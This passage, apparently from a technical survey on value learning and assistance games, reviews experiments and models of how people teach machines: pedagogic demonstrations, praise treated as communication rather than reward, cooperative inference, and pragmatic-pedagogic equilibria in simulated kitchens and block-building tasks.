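In their 2016 paper *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues extended the model to demonstrations. They compare a *literal person*, who acts for the task alone and ignores what a learner may infer, with a *pedagogic person*, who chooses actions partly for what they will tell the learner. In the model, a pedagogic person favours whole routes j that would lead an observer who uses Bayesian IRL to the true reward function R:

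$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R) \;\propto\; P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

The probability on the right is what the observer would assign to R after seeing the route. The demonstrator imagines an observer who expects a Boltzmann-rational person and so treats the demonstration as ordinary behaviour.

Suppose a grid has three possible goals, and the real one is up and to the right. Going right and then up is as short as going up and then right. But someone heading for the goal in the lower right corner would also go right first. Going up first rules out that goal sooner, so under the model, someone trying to show the real goal is more likely to go up first.

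The model also predicts loops. If a step is good evidence and going back isn't misleading, the demonstrator can repeat the step, and the observer will count it as evidence each time. If the step is twice as likely under the true reward function as under a rival, taking it three times makes the odds eight to one.

In this version a detour costs nothing, because the formula ranks routes only by what the observer would conclude. Ho and his co-authors limit detours by capping the length of a route and leaving out very improbable ones. A later version makes the trade-off explicit, by having the person plan ahead over the observer's beliefs as well as the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, who also reused the demonstrations to compare ways of interpreting them, write the pedagogic person's reward for a step as

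$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \kappa\,\big[\,b'(R) - b(R)\,\big]$$

Here b(R) is the probability the observer gives to the true reward function before the step, and b′(R) is the probability afterwards. The weight κ measures how much the person cares about teaching, and at κ = 0 they are a literal person. Ignoring discounting, the bonuses over a whole route equal κ times the total rise in the observer's belief, so a loop that no longer changes that belief adds nothing. If there are eight equally likely reward functions and κ is 8, taking the observer from 1/8 to certainty is worth 7 points, and the person would give up to 7 points of ordinary reward for it.

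Ho and colleagues ran two experiments with workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The first used the grid with three goals, and the researchers analysed data from 59 of the 60 participants. Everyone first found the rewards by exploring. One group then read where the reward was and earned a bonus for reaching it. The other group read "Show your partner that the reward is at location X", and their bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

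The second experiment again had 60 people, of whom the researchers analysed 58, and used a grid with coloured tiles. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe, with no penalty, or dangerous, with a 2-point penalty. This gave eight possible reward functions, and everybody practised all of them. Both groups then knew which colours were safe and earned two cents a point for their own moves. The second group also learned that another person would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that the watcher's points would count towards the bonus of the person they had watched.

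| Average | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: routes that set the goal apart, out of 3 | 1.05 | 1.82 |
| Second experiment: variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Second experiment: share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first such visit | 82% | 87% |
| Second experiment: returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

All four differences were statistically significant. (The test statistic printed for the last row is about half what the printed averages and standard errors imply, but the difference would be significant either way.) The largest was in the loops, which someone only doing the task would have little reason to make. In the first experiment, people showing the goal also swerved more often on the way when it was in the lower right corner, which the model had not predicted. Perhaps they did this to make it obvious that they were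 now heading straight for the goal.

The extra moves people made when showing had a pattern that noise did not explain. Carelessness, represented by a low β, would also produce odd routes, so the researchers fitted an ordinary planner to both groups and let its level of noise vary. The model of showing described the showing group better than this planner did, while the planner better described the group that was only doing the task.

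The two groups in the second experiment earned about the same number of points, but walking over safe tiles didn't lose them any. The experiment shows that people will communicate when it takes only a few keystrokes, but not how much reward they would give up to do so, which is the information an assistance game requires.

Finally, the researchers gave the demonstrations to a standard IRL algorithm, which looks for the reward function that makes the observed moves most likely. Its estimates were closer to the true rewards when people were showing than when they were doing. So an algorithm that makes the isolation assumption can still learn more accurately when people violate it.

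It probably helped that the researchers didn't let the algorithm give a positive reward to any tile except the goal. Without this restriction, the algorithm might have inferred that someone who walked in circles over orange tiles enjoyed them.

### Praise as a signal

People also teach by reacting to what a learner does. The obvious way for a machine to use praise is to treat it as reward and maximize it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people give praise in a way that would make this approach work.

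Imagine an owner who wants a dog to walk four steps along a path and into the house. The owner gives it a biscuit for each step forward, including the last, and does nothing when it steps back. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight home is worth

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 \approx 3.44 \text{ biscuits}$$

Stepping forward and back for ever is worth

$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.26 \text{ biscuits}$$

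If an owner gives a dog a biscuit for stepping towards home, a dog that maximises biscuits will keep stepping back and forth and never get there. This is a *positive reward cycle*, a loop that returns the learner to where it started with a net gain in reward. The owner can break it by giving the biscuit only when the dog reaches the house, or by punishing the step back enough to cancel the gain.

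The same biscuits work well for a learner that treats them as information. Such a learner asks which behaviour the owner has in mind, π\*, and updates on each piece of feedback f:

$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \;\propto\; P(\pi^*)\,\prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

A biscuit for stepping forward is evidence that stepping forward is correct. Ten more biscuits for the same step make the learner more certain of this, but give it no reason to go back and repeat the step.

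If people meant their feedback as reward, they should avoid creating loops that a dog would profit from repeating. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 virtual dogs take one step each on a nine-tile map and responded on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. The researchers also asked which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would think worth having. By this standard, 36 of the 39 people created at least one profitable loop. In a follow-up with 80 people, 36 of the 40 who could give only physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, created such loops, as did 35 of the 40 who could give only verbal feedback.

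People may begin with generous praise and withdraw it once the dog has learned. Two further experiments tested this with a dog that improved on a fixed schedule, whatever anyone did. At the end, it walked a six-step loop through the garden. After two days of perfect behaviour, the loop still earned the dog an average of 0.67, on a scale where the best treat was worth 1. After seven perfect days, it earned 0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. People still rewarded the intermediate steps, but less than before. This weakens the case somewhat, since a patient owner may eventually remove the loops that earn the most reward.

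The last three experiments are the most relevant to machines, because the dogs were real learning algorithms. Each experiment had 180 participants, who each trained one of six algorithms for ten short game days. Two algorithms treated feedback as information about the right behaviour, and four tried to maximise it. People taught all six to stay on the path, and taught the first two to go into the house. They mostly failed to teach this to the maximisers, which went back and forth collecting praise. The same thing happened when the researchers presented the learner as a four-year-old boy on his way to the bathroom.

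The maximisers could have learned the task. In simulations, all six algorithms learned it from a teacher that rewarded the dog highly for reaching the house and punished it for going backwards or into the garden. But people did not switch to anything like this, and gave the maximisers no less praise for intermediate steps than the other learners. In the first of the three experiments, they even gave slightly more to maximisers that planned ahead with a map of the garden. These planners were harder to teach than maximisers that learned by trial and error, because planning made them better at finding loops.

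People who receive feedback also seem to read it as a message. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if its message is clear.

### How well do people teach?

The case for treating value learning as a two-agent problem assumes that the person can roughly anticipate what the machine will conclude. The people who trained reward-maximising dogs apparently couldn't, or didn't act on what they anticipated. For ten days they taught as though the dogs were trying to understand them, when the dogs were maximising reward.

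People in the experiment with the pre-programmed dog were paying attention. Their daily ratings of its ability correlated at about 0.95 with its actual performance. But although their feedback had no effect on the dog, every participant rated it as at least somewhat responsive and considered themselves a fairly good trainer. People seem to find it much easier to see *whether* a learner is improving than *how* it learns.

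People also differ in what they are trying to say. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 participants in their first experiment by their feedback, 15 rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished steps into the garden. Most of this second group had mentioned the house when asked what the dog should learn, so they probably understood the task and may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first. A machine that assumes every reward means "correct step" would misread them. Even people showing a goal in the earlier grid experiment chose the clearer route only about 60% of the time.

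Evidence from people teaching machines is also mixed. In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) built an algorithm that selects the most informative demonstrations, then used it to write advice for human teachers. The advice proved useful in their user study, which suggests that people don't find the best demonstrations by themselves.

In *Teachable Robots*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) had untrained people teach a simulated robot by controlling its reward signal. People used the signal to encourage what the robot might do next, as well as to judge what it had just done, and they gave more positive feedback than negative. Both habits would cause problems for a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which treats reward as feedback on past actions and doesn't correct for the positive bias. People also changed how they taught as they formed an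 idea of how the robot worked.

This seems to conflict with the behavior of the stubborn dog trainers. People may have firmer expectations about dogs and children than about an unfamiliar robot, so they watch the robot more closely for clues. If so, people might teach a machine better when it shows how it learns than when it resembles something familiar.

### When the learner is a machine

How much of this carries over to machines depends partly on whether a machine can use what people produce for each other. In the two sets of experiments by Ho and his co-authors, people who thought they were showing a task to another person helped an ordinary IRL algorithm, but people who praised a dog as if it could understand them misled ordinary reinforcement learners.

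The difference may lie in what happens when a machine takes the behaviour literally. If somebody goes out of their way to cross orange tiles, a literal reading already suggests that orange is safe, and the detour only strengthens the evidence. But a machine that takes praise literally mistakes a comment on its behaviour for a reward to collect, and more praise makes this worse.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used the ultimatum game to test whether people bother to teach when they know the learner is a machine. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. The proposals came from other people or from an AI, and some participants learned that their answers would train an AI to play the game. According to WashU, the researchers' university,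 there were five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each, and the sums were between $1 and $6. The people who thought they were training an AI insisted on a fair share more often, even when this cost them money. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, also reported that people gave up money for fairness in this way.

This result fills a gap left by the grid experiments, where people gave up almost nothing by showing the learner what to do. It is also direct evidence against the isolation assumption for machine learners, since people's beliefs about what would happen to their answers were the only difference. An IRL algorithm trained on those answers would overestimate how much people care about fair splits when nobody is learning from them.

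That estimate would be too high if the machine used it to predict how these people will play with no AI involved. But they may have been telling the machine how they want *it* to behave, and their answers during training could be the better guide to that.

The experiment is still very different from a demonstration, because accepting or rejecting an offer is a single choice, which leaves little room for the detours and loops people use when demonstrating a task. The results establish that people will change what they do for a machine learner, but not that they can work out what a particular machine will infer.

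It is also unclear how much people calculate when they change their behavior. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, distinguish an intuitive response, driven by social norms, from a deliberate attempt to gain by training the AI well. The models of teaching above fit more easily with deliberation, because a person who weighs costs and benefits should stop teaching once there is nothing left to gain. In the 2024 experiments, however, people kept holding out for fair splits after learning that their answers no longer trained anything. Telling people that the machine has stopped learning may therefore not be enough to make them behave as they would have without it.

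## How should a machine read someone who is teaching it?

People may act differently for a learner, so a machine has to assume something about whether the person it watches is teaching. The same action can support different conclusions depending on that assumption. In an example from Milli and Dragan, a machine has to find out whether it may walk on the grass.

A machine watches one person cross a park, where a route over the grass and a route along the pavement are equally good. Before the walk, the machine knows that the pavement is fine and assigns a 50% probability to the grass being off limits.

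If walking on the grass is forbidden, everybody takes the pavement. If it is allowed, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show whoever is watching that it is allowed.

A walk over the grass tells any machine that grass is fine. A walk along the pavement is harder to interpret. A literal machine calculates

$$P(\text{fine} \mid \text{pavement}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1} = \frac13$$

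A pragmatic machine assumes that this person would have used the grass if it were fine. It therefore lowers the chance of seeing them use the pavement when grass is fine from ½ to 0, and its belief that grass is fine drops to 0.

Each machine draws the right conclusion when it watches the kind of person it assumes. A literal machine watching a pedagogic person draws too weak a conclusion. The person took the pavement to show that grass is off limits, but the machine still assigns a probability of 1/3 to grass being allowed. That probability falls to 1/5 after a second walk along the pavement and 1/9 after a third.

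If a pragmatic machine watches a literal person, it draws too strong a conclusion. When grass is fine, this person still takes the pavement half the time, and the machine then becomes certain that grass is not fine. More walks don't correct the error, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by the likelihood of the new evidence, and zero times anything is zero. If the person walks across the grass the next day, the machine has assigned that event zero probability, and the rule gives 0/0.

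These errors matter only if they change what the machine does. Suppose a shortcut over the grass is worth 3 to the person if grass is fine and costs them 1 if it isn't. At a belief of 1/3 the shortcut is worth taking on average, and at 0 it isn't. So the literal machine tramples grass that a pedagogic person has just avoided for its benefit, while the pragmatic machine may take the long way round for somebody who wouldn't have minded. (Milli and Dragan also rank the matched and mismatched pairs by how well they do.)

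### Reasoning about each other until nothing changes

The pedagogic person in this example always picks the clearest route. People who only favour clearer routes can end up in the same place, if they and the machine keep taking each other's reasoning into account. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, study this process in general. They define *cooperative inference* by the two teaching equations of Shafto and colleagues, with α set to 1 and one factor added on the teacher's side. For demonstrations d and possible rewards θ, the person now chooses by

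$$P_{\text{person}}(d \mid \theta) \;\propto\; P_{\text{machine}}(\theta \mid d)\,P(d)$$

where P(d), the person's own prior, covers any tendency to choose some demonstrations over others regardless of what they teach. The machine still applies Bayes' rule to its prior over θ.

When both priors are uniform, the calculation needs only a table with a row for each demonstration and a column for each reward. The entries start as a literal person's choices:

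| | Grass off limits | Grass fine |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 1 | 1/2 |
| Grass | 0 | 1/2 |

Scaling each row to add up to one gives the machine's beliefs. Scaling each column of the result to add up to one gives the choices of a person who anticipates those beliefs. Repeating the two steps is a known procedure called *Sinkhorn iteration*, and in the park it runs like this:

| Rounds of anticipation | Chance the person uses the grass, if it is fine | Machine's belief that grass is fine, after pavement | Machine's average belief in the truth |
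|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (both literal) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 1/7 | 6/7 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The reasoning therefore ends at "always on the grass," and someone who stops after a round or two is still some way from it.

Teaching doesn't always work this well. For tables with as many demonstrations as rewards, Yang and colleagues prove that the machine ends up always right exactly when there is only one way to give every reward its own compatible demonstration. The park example meets this condition. If grass is off limits, the only possible demonstration is a walk along the pavement, so a walk across the grass is left to show that grass is allowed.

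*Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2018) extends the theory to tables of any shape and proves that the iteration always converges if no row or column is all zeros. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) covers unequal priors, and *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) covers lessons in which the teacher gives one example at a time.

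All this assumes that the person and the machine start from the same table. That is a strong assumption about two parties who have never met, but the match doesn't have to be exact. Wang and colleagues show that a small enough change to the starting table makes only a small change to the result. Disagreeing about whether a demonstration is possible seems to be worse than disagreeing about how likely it is. In one of their examples, with three demonstrations and three rewards, raising an entry from 0 to 0.5 moved one of the final probabilities by 0.155, while raising an entry from 1 to 1.5 moved none of them by more than 0.034.

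The park has such a zero, because nobody walks on grass that is off limits. If people stray onto it 1% of the time, the iteration stops with the machine still giving a 9% chance that grass is fine after it sees someone on the pavement. Because that chance never reaches exactly 0, the machine can recover if it was wrong, so an engineer building a pragmatic machine has good reason to leave the 1% in.

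### Wanting dinner instead of a well-informed machine

In cooperative inference, the person's goal is for the machine to know the truth. Someone with a kitchen robot, however, wants dinner and cares what the robot believes only because it affects the meal. Fisac and colleagues adapted the teaching model of Shafto and colleagues to a person who wants a task done, and used it to solve the assistance game.

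Their solution is based on Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ), the total reward the team can expect if the world is in state s, the machine has belief b, the person does a^H, the machine does a^R, and the person's real objective is θ. The person sees the machine's move before choosing their own, because people can usually tell what a robot is about to do once it starts moving.

The person then makes a Boltzmann-rational choice:

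$$\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\big)$$

This is the Boltzmann model of classical IRL with Q\* replaced by the team's value, which includes the help the person gets later if the machine has interpreted them correctly.

The machine sees a^H and updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using the person's choice rule as the likelihood:

$$b'(\theta) \;\propto\; \pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta)\; b(\theta)$$

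The machine doesn't know θ. When its turn comes, it picks the action with the highest expected value, averaged over what the person might want and how they might respond:

$$\pi^R(s, b) = \arg\max_{a^R} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta) \sum_{a^H} \pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta)\; Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

A *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of acting now through the value of the situation that follows, ties these pieces together:

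$$Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s', b', a'^H, \pi^R(s', b'); \theta)\,\big] + r(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

Here s′ and b′ are the next state and belief, and a′^H is the person's next action, drawn from the same choice rule. A *pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium* is a solution to all four equations at once. At this equilibrium, the person teaches as the machine expects, and the machine interprets the person as the person expects.

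The equations are circular. An action's value depends on what the machine will believe after seeing it. That belief depends on how likely the person was to take the action under each objective, which in turn depends on the action's value. Classical IRL has no such loop, because an engineer can work out Q\* for every candidate reward before showing the machine any behaviour.

Fisac and colleagues deal with the loop by working backwards. On the last turn there is no future, so Q is just the reward for that turn. One turn earlier, they look for choice probabilities and belief updates that fit each other, given what will happen on the last turn, and so on back to the start. (Faster algorithms followed.)

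Back in the park, suppose that after the walk the machine has one delivery to make. A shortcut across the grass is worth v to the person if grass is fine, and would be a disaster if it's off limits, so the machine takes it only after seeing the person on the grass. Someone who knows that grass is fine then gains v by walking on it and nothing by taking the pavement. With β = 1 and no discounting, they take the pavement with probability

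$$P(\text{pavement} \mid \text{fine}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{v}}$$

If the shortcut is worth nothing, this is ½, and the machine's belief that grass is fine drops to 33% after a walk along the pavement, just as it does for a literal machine. The belief drops to 21% if the shortcut is worth 1, to 11% if it's worth 2, and below 1% if it's worth 5. The person does the same thing in each case, but avoiding the grass is stronger evidence when they had more to gain from using it.

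A teacher whose goal was to inform the machine would walk on the grass even if the machine had no deliveries to make. A machine that expected such a teacher and saw the person keep to the pavement would conclude that grass is off limits, when the person might simply have had no reason to teach. Milli and Dragan treat both goals as versions of the same game, in which the payoff is either the reward the machine earns or the accuracy of its guess. The choice between them can make a big difference to how the machine interprets behaviour.

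The model also assumes that the person knows the machine's belief b. Fisac and colleagues suppose that people estimate b from the machine's behaviour, and treat people's errors as part of the noise captured by β. That may be reasonable for someone who is a little unsure whether the machine has understood. It doesn't describe the people who trained reward-maximising dogs as though the dogs were trying to understand them. Those people misunderstood how the learner worked, and lowering β only adds random variation around the choices that would be best if they had understood it correctly.

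### Cooking with a simulated person

Fisac and colleagues tried the solution in a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. The person and the machine can both chop and slice, but only the machine can purée tomatoes or toast bread, so the person can't finish the meal alone. The person can't say which recipe they want, and the team scores only if it makes that recipe.

The simplest case has two recipes. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toast, but no spinach. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toast. The person wants soup, but the machine starts out believing they want salad. On the second turn, the person does nothing.

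A literal machine and a pragmatic machine interpret the same moves by a person differently. The literal machine assumes the person acts as if the machine already knew the recipe, so it fails to work out that they want soup. The pragmatic machine reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar signal in a kitchen with meat, bread and tomatoes, where the person wanted either a sandwich or tomato soup. Doing nothing meant *sandwich*, because someone who wanted soup would have started on the tomatoes. In both kitchens, the person who waits wants the recipe that lacks the telltale ingredient. A machine that had only learned "waiting means soup" in the first kitchen would misread the person in the second.

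Fisac and colleagues also ran games with four recipes, in which the machine began with no idea which one the person wanted. The table shows how often the team cooked the right meal:

| Simulated person | Pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium | Standard IRL |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 29% | 24% |
| β = 2.5 | 70% | 38% |
| β = 5 | 97% | 46% |
| Always picks the best action | 100% | 71% |

At β = 1 the person is so erratic that neither method works. As β rises and the person becomes more reliable, the equilibrium method starts to outperform standard IRL. At β = 2.5 it does about as well as standard IRL does with someone who never makes a mistake.

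The person in this test was simulated and chose actions using the same formula that the pragmatic machine used to interpret them. The 97% therefore shows how well the method works if its model of people is exactly right, and doesn't estimate how often such a robot would make the dinner a real person wanted.

The comparison also changes two things at once. In the standard IRL games, the machine interprets the person's behavior literally and the person ignores what the machine will infer. The table therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from better interpretation and how much from teaching.

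Malik and colleagues mixed the pairs in their own kitchen, again with four recipes and simulated people. They built two versions of each machine, one that expected the person to make random slips and one that didn't. These are the success rates with a person who did make slips:

| | Pragmatic, expects slips | Pragmatic, expects none | Literal, expects slips | Literal, expects none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
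| Pedagogic person | 97% | 96% | 75% | 97% |
| Literal person | 41% | 36% | 48% | 38% |

Most of the gain came from the person's teaching. With a pedagogic person, a literal machine reached 97% if it didn't allow for mistakes by the person. A literal machine that did allow for them reached 75%, possibly because it treated some of the person's signals as mistakes. In this kitchen, pragmatic interpretation added 22 percentage points over the second machine and nothing over the first.

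Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which twelve people each cooked with a virtual pragmatic machine and a virtual literal one. The researchers told them to make a recipe drawn at random from a set of two to five. The machines did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, but the pragmatic one did significantly better with five. Its advantage over all the games fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08), though ten of the twelve people preferred it.

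Malik and colleagues' study had only twelve participants, ten of whom had a technical background. Its evidence therefore looks less strong than they say, though they also call the study very preliminary. The researchers also told participants which machine was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that didn't, which could have affected both how participants played and what they thought of the machines. Even so, many participants said they behaved in much the same way with both. One said she picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible, whichever machine she was working with. If that is common, people may teach without first checking whether the machine expects it.

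### Two buttons and too many conventions

The equations can have more than one solution. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person presses a red or a blue button to have a robot pick up a red or a blue object. Most of us would expect the red button to mean the red object, but the reverse also works. If the person believes that the robot takes the red button to mean the blue object, they should press red when they want blue, and the robot should then keep reading it that way.

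It's easy to check this against the equations. Say that the right object is worth 1, pressing a button costs nothing, β is 5 and the robot starts with no idea which object the person wants. If the robot matches colours, the person presses the matching button with probability

$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5} + 1} \approx 99.3\%$$

The robot is therefore 99.3% confident in the matching colour, and picking it up is the correct choice. Swapping the colours throughout gives the same numbers. If the person uses one convention and the robot uses the other, they succeed only 0.7% of the time.

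In a third solution, like the one in Hadfield-Menell's lava example, the robot ignores the buttons, people press them at random, and the team succeeds half the time.

With more options, there are more possible conventions. Five buttons and five objects can be paired off in 120 ways, and each pairing works equally well if both sides use it.

Cooperative inference can't choose between them unless the entries in its starting table differ. If the entries are all equal, scaling the rows and columns keeps them equal. Wang and colleagues prove that a uniform table gives the worst possible result, which for two buttons is a coin toss.

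A slight initial preference may or may not grow into a convention. Suppose both sides start out expecting people to press the matching button 60% of the time. If people choose in proportion to the robot's belief, the figure stays at 60% however long the two reason about each other. If they choose more decisively, in proportion to the square of the belief, it climbs to 69%, 84% and then 96% over successive rounds of reasoning. If the figure had started at 40%, the same process would have led to the opposite convention.

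So the convention depends on where the reasoning starts, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* starts from a literal person. In its example, a person and a robot are finishing a small tower of blocks. One possible shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. A person building alone could start the second shape with either block, but only that shape needs a block on top. The pair therefore arrives at a convention in which a block on top means the second shape and a block at the side means the first.

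The paper compares this convention to a *focal point*, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for a solution that people pick because it stands out. For example, two strangers who have to meet in a city without arranging a time might both choose noon. In the tower example, the task itself makes a solution stand out. The button task provides no focal point, because someone who ignored the robot would have no reason to press either button.

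Their colours help, because people have matched colours all their lives. *Regularized Conventions* (2023) models how people understand language using this kind of expectation. The model finds pairings of expressions and meanings that earn a high reward while staying close to default meanings, and it accurately predicts people's judgments in several tasks. A robot could likewise treat "red means red" as a default and depart from it only when it gained something by doing so.

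That works as long as both sides find the same thing obvious. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that guaranteeing this requires the players to share a measure of what stands out and a way of breaking ties. A machine may not meet these conditions. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) suggests defining a focal point as the equilibrium that a given population learns most easily. By that definition, a group of machines that learned by trial and error could settle on a convention that no person would have guessed.

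Sometimes nothing stands out, as in the lava example, where neither left nor right has anything to do with lava. Practice may help. *Optimal protocols for the most difficult repeated coordination games* (2020) describes games that have no focal point at first but acquire one after a few rounds, because the players can refer to what they have tried. A robot that correctly interpreted a left turn on Monday has some reason to interpret a left turn the same way on Tuesday.

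The robot also can't use focal points to determine whether the person is following a convention at all. The person might have pressed the red button because it was closer.

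## Can the two-sided reasoning be computed?

Fisac and colleagues solved their equations for kitchens with two and four recipes. A useful assistant would face many more possible goals and have to work out its answer while the person waited. The computation is hard because the machine has to plan over its own future beliefs as well as the state of the kitchen.

### The cost of planning over beliefs

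A kitchen with three ingredients has a limited number of states, but the machine's belief can take infinitely many values. Planning methods for POMDPs handle this by listing *conditional plans*. A conditional plan specifies what the machine does now and which plan it follows after each possible action by the person. For example, the machine might prepare meat, then bread if the person prepared bread, or tomatoes if the person prepared tomatoes. Each plan has a value under each possible goal, and its value at any belief is the average of those values, weighted by the probability the belief gives each goal.

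The number of plans grows very quickly with the number of turns left. Suppose both players can add bread, add tomatoes or wait. With one turn left, the machine has 3 plans. With two turns left, it has 3 choices now and 3 possible plans after each of the person's 3 actions, which makes 3 × 3³ = 81. With three turns left, there are about 1.6 million. Solvers discard plans that are not the best at any belief, which slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

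An assistance game has many more possible plans, because the imaginary coordinator also has to give the person a list with one action for each possible goal. With two possible recipes there are 9 such lists, so the coordinator has 27 choices per turn instead of 3, and 531,441 two-turn plans instead of 81.

Malik and colleagues found that the planner doesn't need to search through the lists. It works backwards from the last turn, so it already knows how the machine will respond later to each of the person's actions. The person knows the goal θ. For each θ, the planner can therefore look up which action is best for the person and ignore the rest. If σ is a plan that starts with the machine's action a^R, and σ(a^H) is the plan that follows when the person does a^H, the plan's value is

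$$V_\sigma(s;\theta) = R(s;\theta) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; V_{\sigma(a^H)}(s';\theta)$$

The maximum over a^H replaces the search through lists. The number of choices per turn falls from |A^H|^|Θ| × |A^R| to |A^R|, or from 27 to 3 in the example, and the researchers prove that the result is still optimal. They timed both methods in a kitchen with two ingredients:

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
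|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, and the modified one took five seconds. Approximate solvers with the same change could handle kitchens with six or seven ingredients.

The change also means the planner no longer has to assume that the person always picks the best action. The planner can replace the maximum with an average over what the person might do, as long as their choice depends only on the values of their actions. The Boltzmann-rational model meets this condition.

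The reduction in computation is all on the person's side, though, and the machine's possible plans still multiply with every turn. Malik and colleagues limited the games in their pilot study with people to two turns because they could solve longer ones only approximately.

### Four levels of reasoning

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac consider even the faster method too slow for a robot that has to respond as it works. They set the general problem aside and make two simplifications to find games that are easy to solve.

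One simplification is to assume that the machine will know the goal θ after the current turn, which reduces the rest of the task to ordinary planning. Q^O(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the total reward if both players know θ from the next turn on. The assumption is usually too optimistic, since most machines stay unsure for longer than one turn.

The other concerns how far the players think about each other. Instead of looking for a full equilibrium directly, Lazarski and Fisac build up four levels and stop:

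- **Level 0** is a literal person, who is Boltzmann-rational and acts as if alone.
- **Level 1** is a literal machine. It updates its belief as if watching the level-0 person, then picks an action with some noise.
- **Level 2** is a pedagogic person, who anticipates how the level-1 machine will respond to each action.
- **Level 3** is a pragmatic machine. It updates its belief as if watching the level-2 person, then picks the best action.

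Only the level-3 machine runs, and the other three are part of its calculation. They extend the chain of best responses in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' proof, which stopped at the person's response to an IRL machine.

The level-2 person values an action by averaging over what the level-1 machine might do next:

$$Q^{H2}(s, b, a^H; \theta) = \sum_{a^R} \pi^{R1}(a^R \mid s, b', a^H)\; Q^O(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

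Here b′ is the literal machine's belief after it sees a^H, and π^R1 gives the probabilities of its responses. These probabilities follow the Boltzmann formula with noise parameter β^R, and a larger β^R means fewer mistakes.

### A tower of blocks

Lazarski and Fisac's example is the half-finished tower, in which two blocks already stand on top of each other. The person places the next block and the robot places the last one. The low shape needs both at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. A block in a right place earns a point and a block in a wrong place loses one:

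| Person places | Robot places | Total if the low shape is wanted | Total if the tall shape is wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| side | side | 2 | 0 |
| side | top | 0 | 2 |
| top | side | 0 | 2 |
| top | top | −2 | 0 |

A literal person who wants the low shape always places their block at the side. One who wants the tall shape can start with either block, so they choose at random. If b is the robot's initial belief in the low shape, a literal robot that sees a side placement updates to

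$$\frac{b \cdot 1}{b \cdot 1 + (1-b)\cdot \tfrac12} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

Lazarski and Fisac call this an *inference ceiling*. The ambiguity comes from the tall shape having two equally good first moves, so assuming that the person makes fewer mistakes doesn't raise the ceiling. A literal machine in the park has the same ceiling after a single walk along the pavement.

The ceiling is a serious problem when b is below 1/3, because then 2b/(1+b) is below 1/2. Suppose the person wants the low shape. If they place a block at the side, the robot still gives the tall shape the higher probability and puts its block on top. If they place a block on top, the robot gives the tall shape probability 1 and puts its block at the side. The robot therefore builds the tall shape whatever the person does.

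How low the ceiling is depends on how many good moves each goal has. If an action is one of k equally good moves for the true goal and one of m for the rival, the ceiling is

$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)}$$

With b = 0.2, k = 1 and m = 2, this is 1/3. If the tall shape had ten equally good first moves instead of two, a side placement would be less likely to be a coincidence, and the robot could reach 71%. If both goals have the same good moves, and each move is equally good for both, the robot learns nothing.

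### How the anticipating person breaks the tie

Take b = 0.2 and β^R = 1. After a side placement, the literal robot believes in the low shape with probability 1/3. By its own estimate, another side block is then worth 2/3 and a top block 4/3. It chooses the side with probability

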